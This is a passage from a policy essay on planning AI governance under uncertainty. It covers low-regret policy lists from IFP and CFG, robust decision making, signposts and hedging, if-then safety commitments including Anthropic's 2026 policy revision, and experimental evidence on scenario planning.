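Both routes seem to matter, based on IFP's figures published in Noahpinion. American companies have access to about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones and are about eight months ahead. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its best model, Kimi K3, on Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand. If so, Chinese developers still want American chips, and controls that cover only sales miss the ones they rent. Tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage from tenfold to well over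 a hundredfold, but IFP expects this to add only several months to the lead. Preventing distillation might add about seven months, by an industry estimate. An official who accepts these figures would tighten the chip controls but wouldn't rely on them alone.

The value of other policies depends much more on which world we are in. Sullivan and Feldman would consider a new Manhattan Project in World One, where the first country to reach superintelligence might keep its lead. They think it probably unnecessary in World Two, since China isn't racing. In World Three, a single national champion would bring little security because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Releasing safe versions of important systems for anyone to use may be the better course in World Seven, but in World One it would give away the lead the government was trying to protect.

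### How CFG went from forty options to twenty

CFG's *AI Preparedness* comes close to applying the "good enough everywhere" rule to real proposals for Europe. CFG's researchers began with more than forty measures from their own work and other studies, and looked for those that would do well in all five of their scenarios. To stay on the list, a measure had to help in several futures, be concrete enough to carry out, and fit with the others.

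Seven staff members assessed the measures independently. They scored each measure from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation. They also noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or might backfire, said how confident they were in recommending it, and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept the twenty measures that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those that staff recommended with high confidence and often chose as favourites.

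A measure was flagged as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven saw significant risks in particular scenarios, or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about. The flag was a warning and did not rule the measure out. CFG doesn't say which of the twenty measures were flagged, which is a pity, because a minister should look hardest at those.

Requiring three people to agree also makes it easy to miss dangers that few evaluators notice. Suppose a measure has a flaw and each of the seven evaluators independently has a 30 per cent chance of spotting it. There is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one will spot it, but only about a 35 per cent chance that at least three will. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but each would only require someone to read a paragraph about a risk.

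Each of the twenty measures has a short verdict for every scenario. The table gives the verdicts for two of them. One is to hire AI specialists into government at close to industry pay. The other is to create Special Compute Zones, areas with fast permits for data centres and their power supply, preferably on old coal plant sites that already have strong grid connections.

| Scenario | Hiring AI specialists | Special Compute Zones |
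|---|---|---|
| Plateau: progress slows | Valuable for managing everyday use, though less is at stake | Valuable for running existing systems efficiently |
| Big AI: a few firms dominate | Important for regulating those firms | Essential as an alternative to foreign cloud services |
| Diplomacy: countries cooperate after an incident or a credible warning | Vital for negotiating agreements and designing checks | Important for hosting secure equipment for those checks |
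| Arms Race: the United States and China compete | Essential for assessing risks and acting decisively | Critical, because Europe needs compute under its own control |
| Takeoff: AI automates its own research | Essential for the same reasons as in Arms Race | Critical for the same reason as in Arms Race |

The case for hiring specialists is convincing because they cost little compared with data centres and a government seems unlikely to regret hiring them in any scenario. The main danger is delay. CFG notes that security clearances can take 6 to 18 months, so in a scenario as fast as *AI 2027*, a government that started recruiting when the takeoff became visible might not have its new staff cleared before the takeoff ended.

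The zones resemble the cautious version of the data centre programme, in which the government provides land and grid connections and leaves the chips to others. Private firms pay for most of the building, so the state loses little if those firms don't come. But CFG doesn't describe a collapse in demand for compute in any of the five scenarios, and that is the future in which the zones would be worth least. CFG's researchers partly recognise this. They want governments to commission detailed scenarios of demand, and warn that investing too much could bring poor returns or a political backlash.

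A more general weakness is that none of the verdicts is negative. The lowest are phrases such as "less relevant" or "less urgent". The verdicts describe benefits, while costs appear separately as points to consider. A new research agency rated "less critical" in Plateau might well cost more than it is worth in that scenario.

Scoring measures one at a time also fits badly with CFG's advice that governments should not pick and choose from the list. A European research centre for AI, for example, would need the compute from the zones. If partial adoption brings so little benefit, the evaluators should have scored the whole package in each scenario, and also a half-finished version, since governments often stop halfway.

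### Low regret by what test?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" automated AI research, which means deliberately managing its speed. IFP responded in August with its 23 recommendations, which would prepare for pacing without starting it. To qualify, a measure had to

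- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers never arrive
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

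The requirement that a measure be worthwhile even if the danger never arrives is the closest to "low regret", but it sets a minimum score only for the safe scenario. Regret in the technical sense also depends on how far the measure falls short of the best policy in the dangerous scenario. Suppose the government merely published an annual report on AI, with a payoff of 1 in each of the three scenarios in the invented table. The report would pass IFP's test but have a regret of 9 if progress was fast.

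Many of the 23 measures look cheap for a government. Noahpinion gives figures of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models, and $37–50 million for a trial data centre secure enough to resist theft by foreign states. A little money for verification technology might make a big difference, because by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. Better computer security and earlier warning of epidemics would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

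The export controls are harder to defend as low-regret. Recommendations 15 and 16 would tighten controls on chips and on the machines that make them, without allied governments' agreement if necessary. In World Seven, such controls bring less benefit and could do harm. They would also annoy the countries whose firms make the machines and whose help the United States would want for any agreement on AI. IFP argues that a longer lead gives the United States more time and more leverage. This may well be right, but it depends on the assumption that chips limit what China can do.

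IFP's test also mainly covers what happens if the danger turns out to be small, but a measure can do harm if the danger is large. Two of the recommendations would make it easier to build American data centres and supply them with electricity. If AI research is about to run out of control, more compute could speed it up. IFP would answer that a lead lets the leader slow down safely, but this helps only if the leader does slow down. A fair test would score these measures in a scenario where the leader doesn't.

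### Do such lists favour mild and familiar measures?

People who expect fast progress can object that lists like these leave out the drastic measures that the most dangerous future would require. The arithmetic partly supports them. In the invented table, the annual report has a maximum regret of 9 and strict control has 14, so the annual report ranks above strict control under the regret rule.

The published lists also show some bias of this kind. CFG says it preferred robust and tractable measures to those highly specific to one scenario or politically hard. Neither list includes a new limit on the capabilities of AI developed at home. Many of the entries had supporters long before anyone tested them against scenarios, and a measure that its supporters want for other reasons passes the "worth having anyway" test almost automatically. For example, integrating Europe's capital markets is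 an old project, and Noahpinion notes that IFP had already proposed the $84 million budget.

The complaint is only partly fair. Three of the 19 CFG options with a published score for political tractability have the lowest possible score, including reforms to protect tax revenue if AI replaces workers. Some of IFP's ideas are unfamiliar, such as a contest in which teams run real AI workloads on small computing clusters, sign mock treaties about their use, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team has cheated.

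Mild measures can also make drastic ones possible. Clark (2026) makes this point about the 23 recommendations in *Import AI 468*, saying they would give countries, above all the United States, more options. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the measures would affect. The payoff table leaves out the option to switch later because it treats the choice as final. Suppose that in the fast scenario a government with good specialists has a 50 per cent chance of switching to strict control in time to score 9, and otherwise scores 4 as before. Capacity-building then scores 6.5 on average in that scenario, and strict control beats it only if the chance of fast progress is above 62 per cent.

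The effect could also go the other way. Ministers who have funded a monitoring centre may feel that they have dealt with AI and resist doing more. If that cut the payoff of capacity-building in the fast scenario to 2, strict control would be better once the probability of that scenario reached about 47 per cent. The value of a low-regret list in a dangerous future therefore depends heavily on what the government does next.

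One practical remedy is to publish a second list for measures that do very well in one scenario and badly in others, noting what each would require. For example, it could include a licensing law, with the draft text and staff the law would need. Ministers could then decide separately whether the stakes ever justify adopting such a measure early, which they can't do if the selection process has already removed it.

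### Thousands of computed futures

A policy can also fail because of a combination of conditions that nobody thought to write a story about. Robust decision making is a way of searching for such combinations by computer. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Instead of predicting the future and choosing the best policy for it, analysts start with a policy and ask in which futures it would fail. The work has six steps:

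1. Build a model that calculates how the policy turns out, given values for the things nobody knows.
2. Choose a plausible range for each unknown, without deciding which values are likely.
3. Have a computer draw thousands of combinations and run the policy in each.
4. Define failure, and mark the futures in which the policy fails.
5. Search for a few simple conditions that describe most of the failures.
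6. Change the policy to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

Analysts judge the results of the search in step 5 mainly by two measures, coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all the policy's failures that meet the conditions, so high coverage means that the conditions miss few failures. Density is the policy's failure rate among the futures that meet the conditions. When it is high, the conditions include few futures where the policy works.

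The reporting rule for large training runs is a small example, again with invented results. Three things are unknown: how fast efficiency improves (up to sixfold a year), how long the agency takes to understand a report (up to 12 months), and how long officials need to lower the compute threshold (up to four years). The rule fails if most dangerous models come out before ministers receive a usable warning. In a computer simulation of 1,000 futures, the rule fails in 200.

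| Conditions | Futures that meet them | Failures among these | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency improves more than fourfold a year | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| The same, and the agency takes more than six months | 200 | 160 | 80% | 80% |
| Both of these, and lowering the threshold takes more than two years | 100 | 96 | 48% | 96% |

Nearly every failure meets the single condition in the top row, but the rule still works in more than half of the futures that meet it. When all three conditions hold, the rule almost always fails, but more than half of its failures occur in other futures. The middle row is probably the most useful because it is short enough for a minister to remember and suggests what to change, either by lowering the threshold automatically every year or by hiring enough staff to read reports faster.

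The analysts would then test the changed rule in the same 1,000 futures. If the change is an automatic threshold, they might find only 70 failures, mostly in futures where so many companies must report that the agency cannot keep up. They could address this overload in the next round.

The computer drew the values evenly from their ranges, regardless of which were likely, so the 200 failures do not mean that the rule has a 20 per cent chance of failing. Analysts bring in probabilities at the end, and often need only rough ones. Suppose an automatic threshold loses 1 point in every future, because it brings in more companies, and gains 10 points whenever both conditions in the middle row hold. It is worth adopting if the chance of both conditions holding is above 10 per cent, so officials can agree to adopt it even if they disagree about whether that chance is 20 or 50 per cent.

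Analysts have often used the method for water supply, where they have decades of records and a fair understanding of how rainfall, reservoirs and demand interact. They have nothing comparable for most AI policy questions. No one has a tested equation for how a worrying report changes what a minister does, or how a company reacts when it expects a rule. Governments have tried few AI policies for long enough to measure their effects. People also disagree about what counts as failure. A future in which AI spreads slowly and harms nobody would be a success for someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, but it would disappoint IFP, which wants existing AI to spread faster.

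A large number of futures can also give a false sense of variety. If the model's builders assume that dangerous AI requires huge data centres, none of its ten thousand runs will include a small team that builds it with a few hundred chips. Five well-chosen stories might cover a wider range of possibilities. And if several think tanks based their advice on the same model, its errors would affect them all, whereas today at least some of them might be wrong in different ways.

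The method is much closer to usable for narrow questions about things people can count or measure, such as how long a compute threshold stays useful, whether a data centre earns back its cost, and how quickly a hidden project with a given number of chips could catch up. Some of the 23 recommendations would supply missing data for such models. According to Noahpinion, the US export-control agency would keep a register of AI chips, and companies would be encouraged to disclose how they divide their compute between research and customers and how far their in-house models are ahead of their public ones.

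## Signposts, hedges and reversible steps

In the payoff tables, each policy was a final choice, but a government can also start with one policy, watch what happens and switch. To do that, it has to know what to watch for and have another policy ready. The last three steps of assumption-based planning address both needs. In them, Dewar and colleagues look for signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for every assumption that is load-bearing and vulnerable.

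### Watching, protecting and preparing

A signpost is an observable event or measurement that shows whether an assumption is holding or failing. Shaping actions are meant to keep the assumption true, while hedging actions prepare for its failure. Picnic hosts cannot stop the rain, so they have no shaping action, but they can hedge by clearing space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves. They can wait until it rains to carry the table inside.

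Shell's planners worked this way when considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of their oil and gas markets, and if relations improved, cheap Soviet gas could flood in. The planners therefore watched for reformers in Moscow and named several in advance, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided paying premium prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half their price six months earlier. It also took a shaping action against falling fuel prices by starting research on a cleaner petrol that it could sell for more. Dewar and colleagues take this account from Peter Schwartz, a former head of Shell's scenario team, who gives few details of what Shell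 did once Gorbachev was in power.

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. If the United Nations steps into one conflict in place of the United States, that is weak evidence that the UN is becoming the world's policeman, and someone has to judge how many such cases would be enough. The same is true if a small AI model does well on one test of dangerous capabilities, especially if its developer could have tuned it to the test.

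For the reporting rule, a plan might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tracks risk | Two developers match a dangerous model with a tenth of its compute | Nothing the agency can do alone | Draft a rule that covers the largest developers whatever compute they use |
| The agency can read the reports | Reports take more than two months to interpret, or a quarter of the specialist posts are empty | Pay close to industry rates | Sign a standby contract with an outside laboratory |
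| Developers don't move training abroad | They lease large data centres in countries without the rule | Persuade allied governments to adopt the same rule | Prepare to extend the rule to every model sold in the country |
| Ministers will act on an alarming report | In a rehearsal, nobody knows who would decide | Give one minister the job | Let the agency delay a release for 30 days by itself |

Political assumptions are the hardest to monitor. In the Army's workshop, participants could not find any single event that would show the Army turning away from the world to focus on problems at home. A rehearsal partly solves this, because the government can hold one whenever it wants evidence.

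Planners sometimes want an assumption to fail. For example, a defence plan may assume that China is racing to build superintelligence, even though the planners would much prefer a treaty. Funding inspection technology is then a shaping action, meant to make the assumption false.

To find hedges, planners imagine that an assumption has already failed and work out what they would wish they had done. The reporting rule has six load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions, which could fail in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations. Dewar and colleagues would prepare for the six failures one at a time. This keeps the work manageable but overlooks failures that tend to occur together, as when a government loses interest in AI, stops funding the agency and ignores its reports. A plan for at least the most likely combination is worth adding.

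### The timing rule

No government can carry out every hedge at once. Dewar and colleagues choose which ones to start now by asking how soon an assumption could fail, how well anyone could foresee the failure, and how long the response would take. An action can wait if a warning will come early enough to complete it, or if the action is quick enough to be useful even without a warning. Otherwise the government should consider starting now.

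A signpost is therefore useful only if it appears earlier than the response takes to prepare. Suppose a measure of some dangerous capability doubles every four months and the response takes 18 months. While the government prepares, the measure grows by a factor of

2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

To be ready in time, the government has to start when the measure is at about 4 per cent of the feared level. The table shows how much the measure grows at other speeds.

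| Doubling time | 6-month response | 18-month response | 36-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 512 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 35 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

The last column is realistic for major legislation. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*. The response time must also include the time needed to notice and agree on the problem. If testers need two months to confirm a result and ministers need four to accept it, an 18-month response becomes a 24-month one, and the measure grows 64-fold in that time.

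Current capability measures are too rough to identify 4 per cent of a dangerous level with confidence. A trigger set that low will often go off when nothing dangerous is coming, and officials may learn to ignore it. One solution is to respond in stages, so that the first signal leads only to a minor step, such as more frequent testing, and a later one leads to restrictions. Dewar and colleagues allow for signposts that nobody needs to watch until another signpost has appeared.

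Another solution is to respond faster. If the government has already drafted the law and hired the staff, it might need only six months to act. The measure grows less than threefold in that time, so the government can set the trigger at about a third of the dangerous level, where the evidence is clearer and false alarms are rarer.

### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to plan several policy switches in a row and tries it out on water management in the Netherlands. Planners first work out the conditions under which each policy would stop meeting its goal. A higher dike, for example, may work until the sea has risen by a certain amount. The sea reaches that level sooner in some scenarios than in others, so the dike has a range of possible expiry dates. The planners then draw a diagram like an underground map, with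 policies as lines and stations where the government can change from one to another.

A map for the reporting rule would have at least three lines. The dates for the fixed threshold come from the earlier calculation, which set the threshold at a tenth of the compute behind today's most dangerous model. The dates for the falling threshold come from an invented example in which the agency can read 40 reports a year and receives five in the first year, and the number it receives either doubles or grows by half every year.

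| Policy | Stops working when | Expiry date | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Developers can match today's most dangerous model without reporting | 15 months to 6 years | Either of the policies below |
| Threshold that falls every year | The agency receives more reports than it can read | 3 to 5 years | A rule for the largest developers |
| Rule for the largest developers, whatever compute they use | A small, unknown developer can build a dangerous system | Unknown | Better defences against misuse |

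The fixed threshold could fail in 15 months. If a new law takes 18 months, the legislature can't safely wait for the threshold to fail before starting on a replacement. It should put the yearly reduction into the first law, or at least give the agency the power to make it. People who disagree about how fast efficiency improves can agree on this, because the provision has little downside if the threshold lasts six years.

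The approach works better for water management than for AI policy, because engineers can measure sea level every day and usually have decades to react, whereas a compute threshold may stop working before anyone notices. The map is still useful for finding early choices that rule out later ones. For example, if a law were written entirely around individual models, legislators would have to vote again before the agency could regulate companies instead.

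### What an open option is worth

The data centres from the first example show how much it can be worth to keep a choice open. The programme costs 10 billion, and the buildings and chips are worth 16 billion if demand grows and 3 billion if it stalls. If growth has a 60 per cent chance, building everything now gains on average

0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 7 = 0.8 billion

Suppose the government could instead spend 1 billion on land and grid connections and decide on the rest in two years, when it will know whether demand is growing. Waiting has a price. The total cost rises to 10.5 billion and the finished centres are worth only 15 billion, because the government has missed two years of rent. It therefore gains 4.5 billion if demand grows. If demand stalls, it sells the land and connections at a loss of 0.5 billion. The average gain is

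0.6 × 4.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.5 billion

so keeping the option open is worth 1.7 billion more than building at once. This result depends on the odds. Building at once becomes the better choice when the chance of growth is above about 81 per cent. The minister who put it at 80 per cent would find the two plans almost equally good.

The calculation also assumes that the government will abandon the project if demand stalls. Officials who have bought the land may not want to admit a mistake, and the builders will lobby them to continue. If the government finishes the project anyway, it loses 7.5 billion. If it were certain to finish whatever happened to demand, the staged plan would lose 0.3 billion on average, which is worse than building everything at the start. With these numbers, the staged plan is better only if the chance that the government continues after demand stalls is below about 61 per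 cent. Writing down a stopping rule in advance is one way to reduce that chance.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have tried to write such rules for themselves. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes promises of the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", under which a company delays development or release if the safeguards are not ready. He helped develop the idea in 2023 and is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted it.

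His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The trigger, or tripwire, is an AI whose advice would give someone without deep expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing such a weapon. A developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer could not meet these conditions, it should not even keep the model.

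People who disagree about the future can agree on such a commitment, because those who expect the capability soon get safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. Karnofsky suggests adding a buffer, so that the safeguards apply as a model nears the tripwire. He also accepts escape clauses that let a company stop complying if a rival without safeguards is about to overtake it.

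Testing for the tripwire directly would mean letting people try to build the weapon. Developers therefore mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably harmless, but a pass proves little. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten has the dangerous capability, that all of these pass, and that 40 per cent of the harmless models pass as well. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is then

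0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 22 per cent

This is high enough to justify caution, but it is not much of an argument for stopping a whole industry.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that does not include that pledge.

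Anthropic (2026) argues that the old policy partly achieved its purpose. To meet its own requirements on chemical and biological weapons, the company built filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the policy's first version.

The company gives three reasons for the change:

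- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which settled little, and by the time a long laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its own doubts made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness.
- The safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. RAND described the highest level of protection for model files as "currently not possible".

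Competition was also a reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive similarly says that unilateral commitments made no sense while rivals raced ahead. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, and the company acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

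The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises public goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic had reported passing the threshold for AI research by November. In the February text, passing it triggers ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of important development work and a risk report with outside review, but not a pause. Anthropic listed four more versions of the policy between April and July.

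### OpenAI's high and critical levels

OpenAI's early framework had similar rules. As Karnofsky described it in 2024, the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could not release a model rated high and had to protect the model's files against theft. It had to stop developing a model rated critical. In the weapons category, the high and critical levels both included abilities similar to Karnofsky's tripwire.

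The limits on release and development applied to a model's rating after OpenAI had added its safeguards. The company could therefore still release a model with dangerous knowledge if its filters brought the rating down to medium, so the outcome depended on how well it judged its own safeguards. The limit on development was closer to Anthropic's old pledge, because OpenAI would have had to stop work on a model if it could not bring the rating below critical.

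### Why some triggers hold

Anthropic's triggers worked best when the company could carry out the response alone and keep selling its product. Filters and restricted access cost money, but they leave most of the business intact. A company that paused for a long time could lose its place in the industry, and it would lose more if its rivals carried on. Karnofsky had warned that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

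It also matters who sets the trigger and decides whether it has been met. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote their own rules and judged whether their own models had reached the thresholds, and Anthropic revised its rules before the most demanding part applied. One revision, known largely from the company's own account, isn't enough to show which of these features mattered most, but it does suggest that a government should not rely on a company's promise to pause as one of its hedges.

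Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why firms resist precise triggers. A published trigger takes away flexibility that managers may want later, and one that goes off too easily loses credibility. Someone also has to keep collecting the data, or the warning system becomes an occasional check. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file their if-then plans, including the resources they have set aside. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

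The bond would have to be larger if the trigger is less clear. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause costs a company 2 billion and the chance of proving that its model crossed the line is only 50 per cent. The expected penalty for carrying on is half the bond, so the bond has to be larger than 4 billion. If the test were right and provable 90 per cent of the time, a bond of about 2.2 billion would be enough, so better measurement would make the promise cheaper to enforce.

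### Radical optionality

Instead of relying on companies, a government can build up its own ability to act. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well if it becomes necessary. The authors, from the Institute for Law & AI, state four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, within ten years.
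2. Its capabilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain, and so is the best way to handle them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

On a preview page for the essay, Winter and Bullock list five assumptions, including that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The published list leaves this one out, but the essay still relies on a rough rule that new technologies usually do good in the long run. By the negation test, half of the strategy depends on this assumption. If it is false for AI, the case for preparing survives, but the case for avoiding strict rules in the meantime becomes much weaker.

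The capacities Winter and Bullock would build now resemble those on the low-regret lists. Developers would report safety information to the government, and auditors would later check it. Employees who warn officials about serious dangers would have legal protection, even if no law had been broken. Governments would test models themselves, set security standards for model files and hire more experts than they currently need, perhaps with a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency. The burden on companies can be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

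They also want definitions that an agency can update. SB-1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have taken a new law. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model, though that figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the difference in cost is smaller than it looks. For the same reason, they opposed a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have struggled to reverse such a ban or replace the state laws with federal ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

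The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these preparations. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify the spending many times over, given what is at stake. But a measure with a 5 per cent chance of helping is worth funding only if its benefit would be at least 20 times its cost, and "some benefit" may be much smaller. Specialists and political goodwill are also limited, so a government that uses them on a weak measure has less left for a better one. Most of the measures they propose are cheap enough to justify without this argument.

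A harder objection is that a government may misuse its new abilities or keep them longer than needed. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list for this reason. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation. They recommend oversight by elected politicians and a requirement that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that skill at testing models is much less dangerous if misused than a power to seize them.

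Oversight may not be enough because, as they observe, regulation is hard to change once it is in place. They expect most of their measures to become redundant if AI stops improving, but an agency with staff and a budget will rarely volunteer that its work is no longer needed. An expiry date for each power would make legislators decide whether to keep it, though a Congress that passes 27 laws in a year might let a useful power lapse just before it was needed. A reasonable compromise is to fund the staff and testing equipment permanently, and to let any power to delay or restrict a model expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it.

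## What experiments and track records show about scenario exercises

A government can spend months writing scenarios, scoring policies in them and choosing signposts, but there is little evidence on whether this improves its decisions. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. They also mention a field study in which firms that used scenarios grew faster and made higher profits, but thriving firms may have more time and money for such exercises.

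### One vivid story

A detailed outcome can never be more likely than the general outcome that contains it. For example, every future in which spies steal an AI model and the theft starts a race is also a future with a race. People still often judge the detailed version more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether adding detail to a scenario makes it seem more likely. Their 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, were attending a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for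 the invasion and suspension together. The effect was smaller for a question about a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, where the average was 0.22 per cent for the fall alone and 0.36 per cent when the question added a dramatic rise in prices.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these results, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". But the experiment doesn't show which estimate was wrong. The analysts who read only about the suspension may have overlooked the most plausible route to it. Similarly, an official who has never thought about stolen models may underestimate the chance of a race until a story like *AI 2027* describes one.

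People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine what would lead to it. Kahneman and Tversky called this the simulation heuristic, and it favours a plan's supporters. The reporting rule, for example, succeeds only if all six of its shaky assumptions hold, which is easy to picture. The assumptions can fail in 63 combinations, and each combination seems unlikely on its own, even if the chance that at least one assumption fails is more than half.

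Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, accepts that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, because working through specific hypotheses is valuable even if each one is unlikely. That is a good reason to write a detailed scenario, but readers still need a separate estimate of its probability.

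### Several stories

Experiments have had mixed results on whether giving people more than one scenario helps. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) tested how scenarios change the ranges people put around their forecasts. MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins or market share for a strategic issue of their choice, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker concluded that the method seems to counteract overconfidence in the expected future through another bias, because detailed stories make neglected futures seem more likely than they should.

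Kuhn and Sniezek found in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) that students who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than students who read none. The 186 students read one scenario, two or none, then forecast a quantity such as world population over the next fifty years. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

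Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker didn't, and Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The studies also measured different things. A minister could leave a workshop with a wider range of dates for AGI and still feel more confident about the forecast, so an organiser should ask participants both for their range and for how confident they feel. A wider range is usually an improvement because, according to *Unpacking the Future*, ranges that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time typically contain it only 50 to 60 per cent of the time.

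The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years scoring political experts' forecasts. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that scenario exercises led experts to give the alternatives probabilities that summed to more than one, which makes no sense if only one alternative can happen. The experts had found reasons to consider each future more likely without considering any other less likely.

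Probability estimates that add up to more than 100 per cent can change a decision. In an invented example, an official spends a day on the five versions of *AI 2027* and then gives the race a 25 per cent chance, the standoff 20, the long lead 25, the accidents 40 and ordinary progress 40. The total is 150 per cent. Scaled down to 100, the race has a chance of about 17 per cent. If an emergency measure is worth adopting only when the race is at least 20 per cent likely, the official would adopt it at 25 per cent and reject it at 17.

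Seeing opposite scenarios together may also distort how people judge each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand or the level of a stock market index, assuming either a best or a worst case. Those who had also seen the opposite case gave more extreme forecasts. If officials react the same way, scoring an AI policy side by side in the race and ordinary-progress scenarios could lead them to exaggerate its benefits in one and its drawbacks in the other. The effect may not be as large for AI policy, since the experimental tasks were very different.

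### Experts with real investments to judge

Phadnis and colleagues studied people much more like those who would advise a government. They ran workshops at three American transport organisations, where invited executives, planners and other specialists judged investments such as roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert gave recommendations before the workshop, after a morning spent on one scenario, and after hearing how the investments performed in the other scenarios.

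Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. At an ocean port, 69 per cent of the judgements changed, but average confidence, on a scale where 1 means certain, went only from 0.811 to 0.814. Some of those judgements might have changed even if the organisers had just asked the same questions twice. The study had no control group, so there is no way to tell how many.

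The effect of a single scenario is clearer, because the organisers assigned the scenarios at random within each type of expert. When an investment had done well in an expert's scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements moved in its favour, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. When it had done badly, only 31 per cent did. One imagined future had influenced the experts' advice, even though the question was still about the next 30 years in general. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent overall.

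This supports the worry about single-scenario bets, though the effect is modest. The method may exaggerate it slightly, because the experts' own group votes determined which investments counted as useful in a scenario, and people who have just voted for a railway may want to stay consistent with that vote.

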